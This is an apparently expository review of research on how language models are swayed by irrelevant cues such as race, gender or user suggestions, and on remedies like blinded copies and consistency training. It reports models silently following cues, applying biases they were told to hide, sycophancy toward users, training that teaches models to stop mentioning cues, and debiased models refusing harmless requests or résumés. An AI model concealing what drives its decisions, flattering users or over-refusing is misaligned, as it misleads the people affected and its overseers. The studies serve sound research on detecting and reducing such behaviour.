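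To test the search, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed Gemma 3 27B to apply certain biases either openly or secretly. The search correctly excluded all 40 open biases and reported 34 of the 40 secret ones. It missed the other six because the model that checked for citations misclassified ordinary financial language as references to the cue. On Gemma 3 12B's loan decisions, all five runs of the search found a gender bias but only two found a bias towards minority ethnicity, so a single run that finds no bias does not show that a model is unbiased.

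### What the silence leaves open

The search is valuable because nobody has to list the suspicious cues beforehand, but somebody still has to judge whether each cue is relevant. Flawless English might be some evidence of how carefully a person filled in a form, or of their job prospects. It may also stand in for national origin, which a lender may have to ignore. The search is also limited to cues that o3 proposes. A model that looks for signs of prejudice is unlikely to propose the "and" that changed Qwen's next word.

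The 30% filter can also miss some biases, because the study's definition of verbalizing a cue includes dismissing it as "not a factor." A model could therefore call an applicant's race irrelevant, still be influenced by it, and escape detection. This matters most for Grok, which mentioned one race-related cue in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1.

The model may leave a bias out of its stated reasoning because it doesn't recognise the influence, because it has learned to write explanations that sound like a loan officer's, or because it is concealing the cue. The search can't distinguish between these explanations, since it reported the biases Gemma had been told to hide in the same way as those that arose without any instruction.

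Gema and colleagues provide some evidence on the first two explanations. Eleven of their models rated the cues on their own, and each identified the implied preference more than 80% of the time. Failure to understand the cue therefore can't explain most of the silence, though understanding a cue is different from recognising its influence. The researchers also instructed the models to attribute relevant information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, which should reduce the silence if it is only a habit. Silent adoption of cues from tools fell in GLM 5.2 and the two DeepSeek V4 models. In the three Qwen 3.5 models, the main change was a rise in silent adoption of cues in the user's message. Habit may therefore partly explain the silence in some models, and these results don't establish deliberate concealment.

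### Whether explanations help predict behaviour

An explanation that omits some influences may still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps an observer predict its next. A model might say whether a patient has heart disease and explain why. Five other models then predicted its answer for a similar patient who differed in at most two features, with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

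$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 75% to 82.5%, the gain is 0.075/0.25, or 30% of the possible improvement. Across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases, including ones on income, breast cancer and moral dilemmas, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Mayne and colleagues prefer this measure to planted hints because they expect capable models to stop following hints, leaving nothing to explain. The open-weight models Young tested still followed the hints 20% to 45% of the time.

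Explanations also misled all five predictors in about 5% to 15% of cases. GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

To test for privileged access, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The model's own explanation produced a larger gain in all five model families, but only by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. For the GPT-5 models, the gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another model's. Explanations from other models could therefore provide about 90% of the benefit. The other models had seen only the one decision, so they might have done better with more examples of the model's behaviour.

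These gains are compatible with the explanations not mentioning religion. If the 60–30 example had 1,000 pairs, 91% of applications would receive the same decision in both versions. A predictor could ignore the cue and still be right nearly every time, so an explanation could score well without mentioning it.

*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, from an overlapping group of researchers, reached a more negative conclusion with a test that required more exact answers. Seven models made predictions, such as whether a person of a given age and education earned more than $50,000, and then had to change the details so that their own prediction would flip. The researchers had collected each model's predictions for every combination of details, so they knew the smallest change that would work.

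When the models could make edits of any size, they nearly always succeeded, but the edits were needlessly large. When asked to turn a cheap house into one worth over $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house with the most rooms and floors 46% of the time. When the researchers asked for the smallest sufficient change, the edits were usually too small. The average success rate on the income task fell from 97% to 36%, and no model found the exact minimum more than 32% of the time on any task. o3 could compare the sizes of edits perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain its failures. The researchers examined 30 reasoning traces from a DeepSeek-R1 model and found no attempt by the model to predict its own answer. It often wrote as if another system were making the decision. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, likewise found that models'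 predictions were often inconsistent with the changes they had proposed.

The two results are consistent if models can often identify which features affect their answers and in which direction, but not by how much. The explanation "older people tend to earn more" helps an observer predict the model's next answer, but it doesn't give the age at which that answer changes. To discount a postcode, a model needs the size of the effect as well as its direction, so the failure to locate decision boundaries is more relevant to that task.

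## Asking a model to ignore a cue, and letting it consult a copy that never saw it

The easiest way to make a model discount a cue is to tell it to. A lender could add "ignore the applicant's gender" to every prompt without retraining the model or editing its activations. But to follow that instruction exactly, the model has to give the answer it would have given without the cue, even though the cue is still in its input. This requires correcting for the cue's effect by the right amount, and models seem to predict the direction of such effects better than their size.

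### Pretending not to know

People also fail to ignore what they know, as in hindsight bias. For example, someone who knows how an election ended overestimates how predictable the result was. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) notes that this bias affects people of all ages and persists when experimenters tell people to overcome it or reward them for successfully pretending not to know.

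Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, looked for a similar failure in nine models by telling them to forecast events using only knowledge from before January 2023. The models had probably seen the outcomes of 201 of the 477 questions in training, and could not have seen the others. They scored the forecasts with the Brier score, $(p - y)^2$, where *p* is the forecast probability and *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. The instruction closed only 48% of the gap in scores between the two sets of questions.

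To check whether the unseen questions were simply harder, the researchers took questions from late 2024, which came before DeepSeek-V3.2's training cutoff but after GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek did better on these, scoring 0.136 to GPT-5.1's 0.204 (lower is better), although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that neither model had seen. The gap between seen and unseen questions was larger in reasoning models than in the others, even though 98.8% of their chains of thought mentioned nothing after the cutoff.

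The best current models are good at a related task, keeping a fact out of what they say. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, had models play characters who could not hear or understand a remark that was in the model's input. The eleven smaller open models revealed the remark's content in most replies, although most of them correctly stated what the character could perceive. GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 almost never revealed it. A model can do this task by leaving words out, but to ignore a cue in a yes-or-no decision, it has to undo the cue's effect on its answer.

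### Prompts against stereotypes

Early results with instructions looked promising. Gallegos, Aponte and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Debiasing Large Language Models*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on questions from BBQ, a benchmark about stereotypes. In one question, a tutor has a Black student and a white student. One is hoping for an A and the other just wants to pass, and the text doesn't say which is which. The correct answer to every question they used was that the information is insufficient. The bias score is

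$$\text{bias} = (1 - \text{accuracy}) \times (2s - 1),$$

where *s* is the share of stereotyped answers among those that pick a person. It fell from 0.136 to 0.045 when the model first explained which answers relied on invalid assumptions, and to 0.023 when the researchers told it to remove bias from its answer and try again.

A model can lower this score by becoming more cautious, without changing its preferences. If it picks a person on 30% of questions and follows the stereotype in 70% of those picks, the score is 0.3 × (0.7 − 0.3), or 0.12. If it picks a person on only 10% of questions and follows the stereotype at the same rate, the score falls to 0.04. Caution is right when the text gives no answer, so the useful test is whether the model still answers when the text does give one.

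Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) ran that test in *Rethinking Prompt-based Debiasing in Large Language Models*. When they told GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer again without bias, its accuracy on ambiguous questions rose from 79% to 87%. On questions where the text gave the answer, accuracy fell from 89% to 65%, and the share of "unknown" answers rose from 7% to 31%. Llama-2-7B also labelled more than 90% of unbiased answers as biased. These models had apparently learned to associate questions that mention social groups with bias, and the prompts made them over-correct.

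The models in both studies are old, but later work also found such prompts unreliable. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) compared several debiasing prompts and found none that worked consistently across models. One prompt led Llama 3 70B to rewrite the sentences instead of answering the question. *Self-Debias* (2026) reports that generic requests for correction made performance much worse than no correction.

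### Measuring distance from the blinded answer

None of these benchmarks compares the model's answer with the one it would have given without the cue. Christian and Mazor made that comparison for two models, GPT-4.1 and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. They used 65 scenarios that call for a yes-or-no decision about a person, such as whether to approve a loan or award a scholarship, where "yes" is always the better outcome for that person. Each scenario had eight versions, one for each combination of two genders and four races, which makes 520 prompts. Another 65 prompts left out race and gender and used "they" throughout.

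The scenarios came from an older dataset in which a language model had written each version separately. In 91% of the groups of prompts that should have differed only in race, other words differed too. One 60-year-old army recruit was called "elderly" in the version about a white woman and "young" in the version about a Black woman. Christian and Mazor replaced these texts with templates so that only the cue and the grammar around it would change.

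They measured the logit difference between "yes" and "no", and how far it was from the same model's blinded answer. They compared the model's default behaviour with its behaviour under three instructions. In a fourth approach, the conversation contained a redacted copy of the scenario, presented as the model's own rewrite, and the user told the model to consider only that copy.

| What the model was told | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
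|---|---|---|
| Nothing about race or gender | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Say what you would have decided without knowing them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only the redacted copy above | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A shift of 1.34 turns even odds into a probability of about 79%, and a shift of 3.85 turns them into 98%. All four attempted remedies moved the answers further from the blinded ones. The instruction to say what the decision would have been without the information was the worst, even though it describes the task most exactly.

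Some of the shifts mattered, because that last instruction made "yes" much more likely in scenarios where the blinded model would have said "no". But large distances don't always mean different decisions, since a model that is already nearly certain has little room to move.

### Less group bias, worse answers

The same instructions partly reduced the average bias between groups. The two results are compatible because one concerns the gap between groups and the other concerns the distance from the blinded answer. Suppose the blinded logit difference for a loan is 0.5, and the model gives 0 to men and 1 to women. The gap is 1 and the average distance is 0.5. If an instruction moves everyone to 3, the gap disappears but the average distance grows to 2.5. Everyone's probability of approval is then 95% instead of the blinded 62%, for reasons unrelated to their finances.

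When the models could consult the redacted copy, race and gender no longer helped predict either model's answers, but GPT-4.1 was more likely to say "yes" than when blinded, and Qwen less likely. The three plain instructions did less to reduce group bias. Both models still favoured Black people under all three, and Qwen's preference for women became slightly stronger under two of them.

An average over scenarios can also hide biases that point in opposite directions. In a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 and Qwen both overcorrected by a wide margin. GPT-4.1 initially favoured men by 0.67 logits, but favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's gender. Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 after being told not to discriminate.

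Part of the growth in distance may be unrelated to race or gender, because adding an instruction can shift an answer just by changing the prompt's wording. For Qwen, the researchers also changed the opening words of the reply. The study appears to use one blinded answer per scenario, obtained with the plain question. Adding "ignore race and gender" to scenarios that mention neither would show how much the wording contributes. The models had to answer in one word, without reasoning, and both are several generations old. In Zhang's role-playing scenes, Claude Sonnet 5.5 revealed foreign speech that its character couldn't understand in 26% of replies, after a correction for guessing, but in only 3% with more reasoning. More recent models might therefore also be better at following instructions to ignore race and gender, though role-playing is the easier task.

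### Asking a copy

A person can't ask a version of themselves who never heard the news, but a model can do almost exactly that. Christian and Mazor gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model. The intended procedure is as follows:

1. The model receives the full scenario and an instruction to disregard race and gender.
2. It writes a version of the scenario without them and sends it to the copy.
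3. The copy, which has seen nothing else, answers "yes" or "no".
4. The model reads the copy's answer and gives its own.

The models rarely used the tool unless the prompt told them to set the information aside. With no such instruction, GPT-4.1 called a copy 3% of the time and Qwen never did. When told to ignore race and gender, GPT-4.1 called a copy 24% of the time and Qwen 30%. When asked what they would have decided without knowing race and gender, GPT-4.1 did so 35% of the time and Qwen 8%. Telling the models not to discriminate had almost no effect on their use of the tool.

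The models' redactions were also imperfect. Under the two instructions that prompted most calls, GPT-4.1 never mentioned the person's race or gender outright, but 18% to 33% of its calls contained a gendered pronoun, as did 65% to 78% of Qwen's. Some calls left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation. Under GPT-4.1's best instruction, multiplying the call rate by the share of calls without a gendered pronoun (0.35 × 0.82) shows that at most about 29% of cases produced a call that hid the person's gender from the copy.

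The main result comes from a separate test, in which the researchers supplied a correct redaction and a reply from the copy. They measured how the model would answer after a "yes" and after a "no", and combined the two:

$$P(\text{yes}) = b \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says yes}) + (1 - b) \cdot P(\text{yes} \mid \text{copy says no}),$$

where *b* is the copy's own probability of saying "yes". If *b* is 70%, and the model says "yes" 98% of the time after a "yes" and 5% of the time after a "no", the result is 70.1%. Both models mostly deferred. Their answers came closer to the blinded ones than under any instruction alone or with no instruction, and no significant bias for or against any group remained.

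A model that always deferred to the blinded copy would give the copy's answer, so this success doesn't require knowing how race or gender had influenced the model's own answer. The method can work where instructions fail because the model doesn't have to estimate the size of that influence. But the result is only as good as the redacted prompt, since the models mostly accepted whatever answer they were told the copy had given.

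### When the user is one of the parties

Christian and Mazor repeated the experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to side with the user. They wrote both parties' accounts of 60 disputes, such as a quarrel between flatmates over washing up. Every prompt contained both accounts of a dispute, and only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed.

Support for one party, relative to the other, rose by an average of 16.1 logits for Qwen and 9.3 for GPT-4.1 when that party was the user instead of the opponent. In an otherwise evenly matched dispute, a difference of 9.3 would put the user 4.65 logits ahead, which is a 99% chance of a verdict in the user's favour. Qwen's figure stayed above 11 under every instruction. GPT-4.1's fell to between 2.5 and 6.6 under most of them, but telling it not to be sycophantic changed the figure to −5.9, at which the user would win an otherwise evenly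 matched dispute only about 5% of the time.

The blinded copy saw the parties as, for example, "Person D" and "Person Q". Consulting it left much less sycophancy than any instruction alone, but some remained. GPT-4.1 deferred to the copy 83% of the time when its verdict favoured the user and 76% of the time when it didn't. Qwen's rates were 94% and 89%. (The study also gives Qwen's overall rate as 85%, which can't be right if the other two figures are, because an average must lie between them.)

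Christian and Mazor infer that the models were sometimes knowingly sycophantic, because they sided with the user even after seeing the blinded verdict. The evidence for this is thin. GPT-4.1 overrode 24% of the verdicts that didn't favour the user, but it also overrode 17% of those that did, which can't be sycophancy. Only the difference of 7 percentage points needs an explanation that involves the user.

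A small leftover influence would be enough to produce this gap. Suppose the copy's verdict adds 1.37 to the logit difference in favour of whichever party it names, and being the user adds 0.22 in the user's favour. The logit difference in favour of the verdict would then be 1.59 when it favours the user and 1.15 when it doesn't, so the model would defer 83% and 76% of the time. The second influence can have this effect without the model recognising it. An anchor can likewise affect an estimate even when the model has better information available.

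To show that the model was knowingly biased, researchers would have to show that it recognised why it was departing from the copy's verdict. Its one-word answers cannot show this because they contain no reasoning. Researchers could let the model explain its decision, or check how often it overrides the copy in a dispute between two strangers. Overrides are easy to find because the procedure records the redacted prompt, the copy's verdict and the final answer.

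### Deciding what to hide

Using a copy hides only the cues that someone thought to remove. Christian and Mazor's instructions named race and gender, so the models didn't have to discover which cues were irrelevant. Nobody would have told them to remove a cue such as the word "and". The method also can't produce a neutral wording or remove what a model learned in training, such as an election result, because a fresh copy has had the same training.

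If the model chooses what to hide, it may hide too much. Zhang compared two ways of limiting a character's view. The models' use of private messages that the character was allowed to read fell by 41 percentage points when the models filtered the scene themselves, but by only 3 points when software used the game's own records to remove events the character had no access to. The software worked better because it had a reliable list of what each character could perceive, but a lender has no comparable list of which cues are irrelevant.

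Even a short list can be hard to apply. *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026), an audit of a tool that sorts CVs, found that its redaction step removed every email address but only 88% of phone numbers. A middle initial caused the name detector to miss the whole name in "Ada K. Lovelace". After the auditors fixed this, the tool removed 97% of surnames.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) gave models Japanese résumés that differed only in the candidate's first name. Women scored 0.14 points higher on a ten-point scale. Redacting the name removed nearly all of this advantage, while an instruction to disregard gender had no significant effect. But the male and female versions were identical once the name was gone, so the experiment couldn't test whether other signs of gender in a real résumé would affect the score. Redaction also led GPT-4o to refuse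 to assess 42% of the résumés in which a marker replaced the name.

Other cues can stand in for the deleted one. In *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), Tan, Khoo and colleagues added languages, hobbies, activities and volunteering to nameless résumés for jobs in Singapore. The models they checked could identify the intended ethnicity and gender almost perfectly, and across 18 models, hiring decisions tended to favour details associated with Chinese and white men. When the researchers removed the languages, Gemini 3 Flash could no longer identify ethnicity reliably. They had deliberately chosen stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found that gender was still easy to recover from German résumés written by language models, even after anonymisation and gender-neutral rewording, but ethnicity was only weakly recoverable. A thorough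 redactor would have to delete these kinds of details too, including languages that some employers need.

Some decisions require the sensitive information. American law lets a synagogue restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews, for example, and a copy that couldn't see the candidates' religion couldn't apply that restriction. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, tested models on questions where the correct answer treats two groups differently. Four debiasing prompts lowered the scores of three large models in nearly every case. Some models that had correctly said women were overrepresented in an occupation instead said, when given these prompts, that neither sex was.

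Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?*, separated the two judgments that such prompts combine. The model first decides whether group membership should matter, then answers the question. Across ten models and four sets of questions, this procedure was the best of five at recognising legitimate differences in 28 of 40 comparisons. However, a model that saw differences everywhere would also score well on this measure, and people dispute the answers to some of the questions, such as whether to increase Black Americans' representation in a profession. When the researchers corrected the model's judgment about whether group membership mattered, its final answers sometimes stayed the same or got worse.

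## Training a model to answer the same with and without the cue

Consulting a blinded copy requires redacting every prompt and running the model an extra time for every decision. With consistency training, developers do this work in advance. They prepare pairs of prompts that differ only in a cue, then fine-tune the model until it answers the cued prompt as it would have answered the uncued one. The model can then read the full prompt without consulting a copy.

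### One question, step by step

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, introduced the best-known version. It works as follows:

1. Take a clean prompt, meaning one without the cue. Suppose it asks which gas plants absorb for photosynthesis and offers (A) oxygen, (B) carbon dioxide, (C) nitrogen and (D) helium.
2. Record the model's own response, including its chain of thought. Here it reasons that plants build sugar from carbon dioxide and chooses B.
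3. Add the cue, such as a remark by the user that the answer is probably A.
4. Fine-tune the model to give the recorded response *y* to the cued prompt, by minimising $-\log P(y \mid \text{cued prompt})$.

If the user's remark had lowered the probability of "B" from 95% to 40%, the loss on that letter would be 0.92. Bringing the probability back to 95% reduces the loss to 0.05. The calculation doesn't use the correct answer, so if the model had chosen nitrogen in step 2, the training would have taught it to keep choosing nitrogen whatever the user suggested. Developers don't need an answer key, but they must choose the cue, decide that it is irrelevant and be able to write a prompt without it.

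Chua and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 10,000 such pairs, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions to preserve its other abilities. The only cue was a user's suggested answer, which appeared in 64 paraphrases and at various places in the prompt. They chose the suggested option at random, so it was sometimes correct. They measured how many percentage points more often the model picked a particular wrong option when a cue pointed to it. The control was GPT-3.5 Turbo fine-tuned on its own answers to clean prompts.

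| Cue | Before | Control | Consistency training |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 |
| Worked example with a wrong label | 36 | 28 | 10 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 |
| Black square beside an option | 52 | 34 | 21 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 |
| Order of two options | 51 | 48 | 49 |
| Average of all eight untrained cues | 43 | 38 | 27 |

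The influence of the trained cue fell by 86% on question sets that were not used in training. The average influence of the untrained cues fell by 37%, or 16 points. It also fell by about 5 points in the control, so the cued prompts themselves account for a reduction closer to 25%. When the training used one wording of the user's suggestion instead of 64, the influence of the untrained cues fell by only 20%.

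Training the model to resist a user's suggestion had almost no effect on positional bias, which the researchers measured as the share of judgments that changed when two options swapped places. They suggest this was because there was no biasing text for the model to learn to ignore. The training also failed to make GPT-3.5's answers more consistent across ten paraphrases of a question. The order of the options and the wording of the question can't be deleted from a prompt, so neither has a blinded answer to use as a training target.

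Accuracy on clean questions hardly changed (62.9% before training, 61.5% after). But accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0% on some unusual tasks that require the model to repeat a user's mistake, apparently because the trained model gave the mistake too little weight.

### Matching activations instead of words

A user's remark changes a model's activations before it changes any words in the answer, so developers could also train the activations to stay consistent. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) first used patching to check whether this could work. They recorded Gemma 2 2B's activations on a clean question and copied them into its run on the same question with a wrong answer suggested by the user. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time with patching and 49% without it. Patching a single layer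 raised the figure only to 65%.

The figure could not go much higher than 86%. Gemma 2 2B gets 39% of the clean questions wrong, and with three wrong options per question, it would pick any given one about 13% of the time even without the suggestion. Patching every layer therefore removed nearly all of the suggestion's influence.

Activation consistency training tries to make the model produce the patched state without help. Its loss is

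$$\mathcal{L} = \text{average over } t, l \text{ of } \left\lVert h_{t,l}(\text{cued}) - h^{0}_{t,l}(\text{clean}) \right\rVert^2,$$

where $h_{t,l}$ is the activation at token position *t* and layer *l* in the model being trained, and $h^{0}$ is the corresponding activation in a frozen copy of the original model. If an activation had only two numbers, and they were (1.3, 1.6) with the cue and (1.0, 2.0) without it, the squared distance would be 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25. Training at every position made the models behave erratically, so Irpan and colleagues used only the closing stretch of text that both prompts share.

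They compared the two methods on five models, with reasoning switched off in Gemini 2.5 Flash. The first three columns of figures show how often the model avoided a wrong suggestion, and the last three show its accuracy on clean questions, all in per cent.

| Model | Avoided, before | Activations | Outputs | Accuracy, before | Activations | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 64.0 | 61.7 | 61.0 | 58.6 | 61.6 |
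| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 82.4 | 80.0 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 78.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 73.3 | 74.0 | 65.9 | 66.5 | 66.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 80.1 | 79.5 | 81.4 | 83.3 | 82.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 86.7 | 89.2 | 90.3 | 87.8 | 89.1 |

Both methods clearly helped the Gemma models, with little or no loss of accuracy, though on Gemma 2 2B the activation method achieved about 40% of what patching had. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the activation method gained 0.7 points, which is within the margin of error, and lost 2.5 points of accuracy. The output method gained 3.2 points. By the same reasoning as before, a Gemini model with no sycophancy would score about 97%, so most of the suggestion's influence remained. Both methods also made the models comply less often with disguised harmful requests. The output method reduced compliance more, but it led some models to refuse more harmless requests.

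### Practising on many spurious patterns

If training on one cue carries over to some others, training on a hundred might carry over to most. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, tested this with models that answer questions about images. They started with 11,225 questions that GPT-4o had answered incorrectly and kept the 124 in which a misleading feature seemed to cause the error. For example, a person holding an umbrella in sunshine may lead a model to answer that it is raining. For each of these 124 patterns, they generated ten more images with the same feature. They then fine-tuned two open models on most of the patterns, with correct answers, and tested them on patterns left out of training.

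| Model | Unseen patterns, before | After | Ordinary images, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 35.2% | 78.4% | 81.2% | 67.2% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 41.6% | 80.0% | 73.4% | 56.8% |

The gain is large, although the final test has only about 25 of the original questions. Yang and colleagues suggest that the models learned a general skill of avoiding shortcuts and attending to the whole scene. The losses on ordinary images suggest a simpler explanation, that the models learned to reject the most obvious answer. A model could do well in training this way because the answer suggested by the misleading feature is wrong in every training question. The habit would also carry over to unseen patterns, but it would fail on ordinary images, where an umbrella usually does mean rain. Adding ordinary images to the training reduced both the gain and the loss. Qwen then scored 64.8% on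 the unseen patterns and 74.5% on ordinary images.

Warning the models in the prompt helped much less. The researchers told them to first describe any potentially spurious features and then answer without relying on those features. This raised accuracy on all 124 original questions from 37.9% to 51.6% for Qwen, from 35.5% to 50.0% for Llama, and from 16.1% to 41.9% for GPT-4o. Guessing would score 40.7%. GPT-4o started so low because the questions came from its own errors. But the warning hardly affected accuracy on ordinary images. Qwen gained 2 points, GPT-4o lost 2, and Llama stayed level.

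### When the suggestion is right

A user who suggests an answer may know something. Suppose the user is right with probability *r* and otherwise names one of the other options at random. For a question with *K* options, the model should start from the probabilities it would give without seeing the suggestion. It should multiply the suggested option's probability by *r*, multiply the others by (1 − *r*)/(*K* − 1), and rescale the results to add up to 1. With four options and *r* at 25%, all the factors are equal, so the suggestion is irrelevant. Consistency training has the model behave as if *r* were always 25%. But if *r* is 70%, a model that gave A 50%, B 30%, and C and D 10% each should raise B to 75% when the user suggests it.

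*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) measured the downside of this training in two small models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers chose questions that the models got wrong without help and added either the correct answer or another wrong one as a suggestion. After activation training, the rate at which Gemma followed correct suggestions fell from 66% to 9%, and the rate for wrong ones fell from 58% to 4%. The output method and two newer variants gave similar results.

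The researchers are a little harsh in calling this a failure to be selective. The models didn't know the answers to these questions, so they had little basis for telling a good suggestion from a bad one, and they had been trained to ignore both. The problem lies more in the decision to treat users' suggestions as irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues also tried training targets based on the formula above, with *r* at 80%. In Gemma, this suppressed both correct and wrong suggestions less, but no more selectively.

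Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, trained Qwen3-4B using correct answers instead of the model's own. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The prompts included claims such as "90% of people choose X", which were right exactly half the time. On new questions with two options, accuracy rose from 70.1% to 83.3% with a wrong claim, from 83.8% to 91.9% with a correct claim, and from 77.0% to 84.4% with no claim. About half of the gain with a wrong claim is therefore general improvement. The trained model still did better with a correct claim than with none, so it had not simply learned to ignore such claims.

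The training needed a balance of right and wrong claims. When Wang and colleagues trained only on wrong ones, the model became more stable against wrong claims but began to contradict correct ones. The share of its answers that stayed the same when they added a correct claim fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

Transfer was again uneven. When a distracting statement favoured the wrong option, accuracy rose from 45.9% to 85.0%. The paper also reports transfer to claims of expert authority, but accuracy with a wrong claim rose by only 2.5 points while accuracy on clean questions rose by 7.4, so the claim lowered accuracy by more after training than before. As in GPT-3.5, resistance to statements in the prompt didn't extend to the order of the options, and accuracy when the correct option came second fell from 47.7% to 40.9%.

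### What the clean answer brings with it

Copying the clean answer also copies its faults, including the influence of any detail that stands in for the deleted cue. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) tested an extreme case by applying the method to models they had fine-tuned to misbehave. In models already prone to sycophancy, activation training increased it in 18 of 20 runs, by 18.8 percentage points on average. The output method increased it by 10 points on average, but the runs varied too much to rule out chance.

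They explain that these models' clean answers were often already sycophantic. This is plausible, though the clean prompt in their published example is just a request for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, with no opinion to agree with. When they pooled several kinds of consistency training, the harm appeared in base Llama models but was close to zero in the versions with ordinary instruction training. They also tested models with a planted spurious association between words like "ambiance" in a restaurant review and a particular range of ratings. Neither method consistently strengthened or weakened this association.

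The model may also learn not to mention the cue, because the clean response never mentions it, having been written for a prompt without one. In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) looked at questions where adding a cue had switched the model's answer to the one the cue favoured. After training on outputs, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B mentioned the cue less often in those cases, even for cues left out of the training. This is a drawback if the model is meant to disclose what influenced it.

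Part of the drop in how often the models mention the cue may be harmless. The researchers compared one response with the cue and one without, so some answers will have switched by chance. Successful training removes the switches caused by the cue and leaves the chance ones, in which there was no influence to mention. But chance can't explain the whole drop, because the researchers' alternative method reduced the influence of untrained cues at least as much without making the models mention them less.

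That alternative, rate matching, leaves the wording of the response free. It samples 128 responses to each version of a question and compares how often they give the cued answer. If the rate is 40% with the cue and 5% without it, each response to the cued prompt receives the reward

$$-(0.40 - 0.05) \times (T - 0.40),$$

where *T* is 1 if the response gives the cued answer and 0 if it doesn't. Responses that follow the cue score −0.21 and the rest score +0.14, whether or not they discuss it. Imran and colleagues needed only 64 questions for this, compared with about 2,000 for the output method, but the sampling makes each question far more expensive.

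### Whether invariance is knowledge

Knowing that an association is spurious involves four abilities, and consistency training directly targets only one of them, discounting. The developers have already judged the cue irrelevant. The model could come to share that judgment during training, but if it did, it should also discount the user's suggestion when the suggestion appears in a new place.

Gupta and colleagues put every cue before the question in training, then tested the models with the cue in other positions. In Llama, activation training removed 92% of the influence of wrong suggestions at the start of the prompt but only 7% at the end. The output method removed 72% at the start and made the model more likely to follow suggestions at the end. Rate matching worked best in both positions, removing 97% at the start and 62% at the end. Training the output method with cues in all four positions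 extended its effect to the end of the prompt but halved its effect at the start. The models' learning was therefore tied to the layout of the training examples. However, the models were small and answered with a single letter, so they had no opportunity to reason about whether the suggestion was evidence.

The researchers also tested a handful of attention heads already known to carry such cues to the answer. Restoring these heads to the values they had without the cue corrected 60% to 91% of the errors that suggestions and other cues still caused after training, while doing the same to random heads corrected at most 12%. So the model still used the link from cue to answer where training had failed. This doesn't show what happened where training succeeded, but for the activation method, most of the change seems to be in earlier layers, which feed information to those heads.

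Other kinds of alignment training can be just as narrow. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues found that training older Claude models directly on cases like those in a test of misbehaviour improved their scores on that test but not on separate audits. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over better, and reduced its own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero. In Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and often changes behaviour only in narrow contexts. Neither work concerns irrelevant cues, but Kutasov and colleagues' results suggest that examples that convey reasons may transfer further than pairs of prompts that only show the desired answer.

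A model can also say that it should ignore a cue and still follow it. Wang and colleagues compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on written examples of unbiased reasoning. In a sample of 50 responses, the fine-tuned model used the language of independent thinking 89% of the time but drew on knowledge of the subject only 12% of the time. When asked how clocks on a fast spaceship appear from Earth, it wrote that it should not let external authority influence its judgment. It then chose the wrong answer that the authority had recommended, without working through the physics.

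## Training a model to report what influenced it

The model that wrote about resisting authority and then deferred to an authority had copied the wording of its training examples, but its training never checked that wording against its behaviour. A counterfactual test can do this. Suppose a model answers A when the user suggests A, and B when the user makes no suggestion. The statement "the suggestion changed my answer" is then true, whichever answer is correct. Developers can collect thousands of these results automatically and train the model to make the true statement. They don't have to decide whether the suggestion was relevant, because an accurate report includes good influences as well as bad ones.

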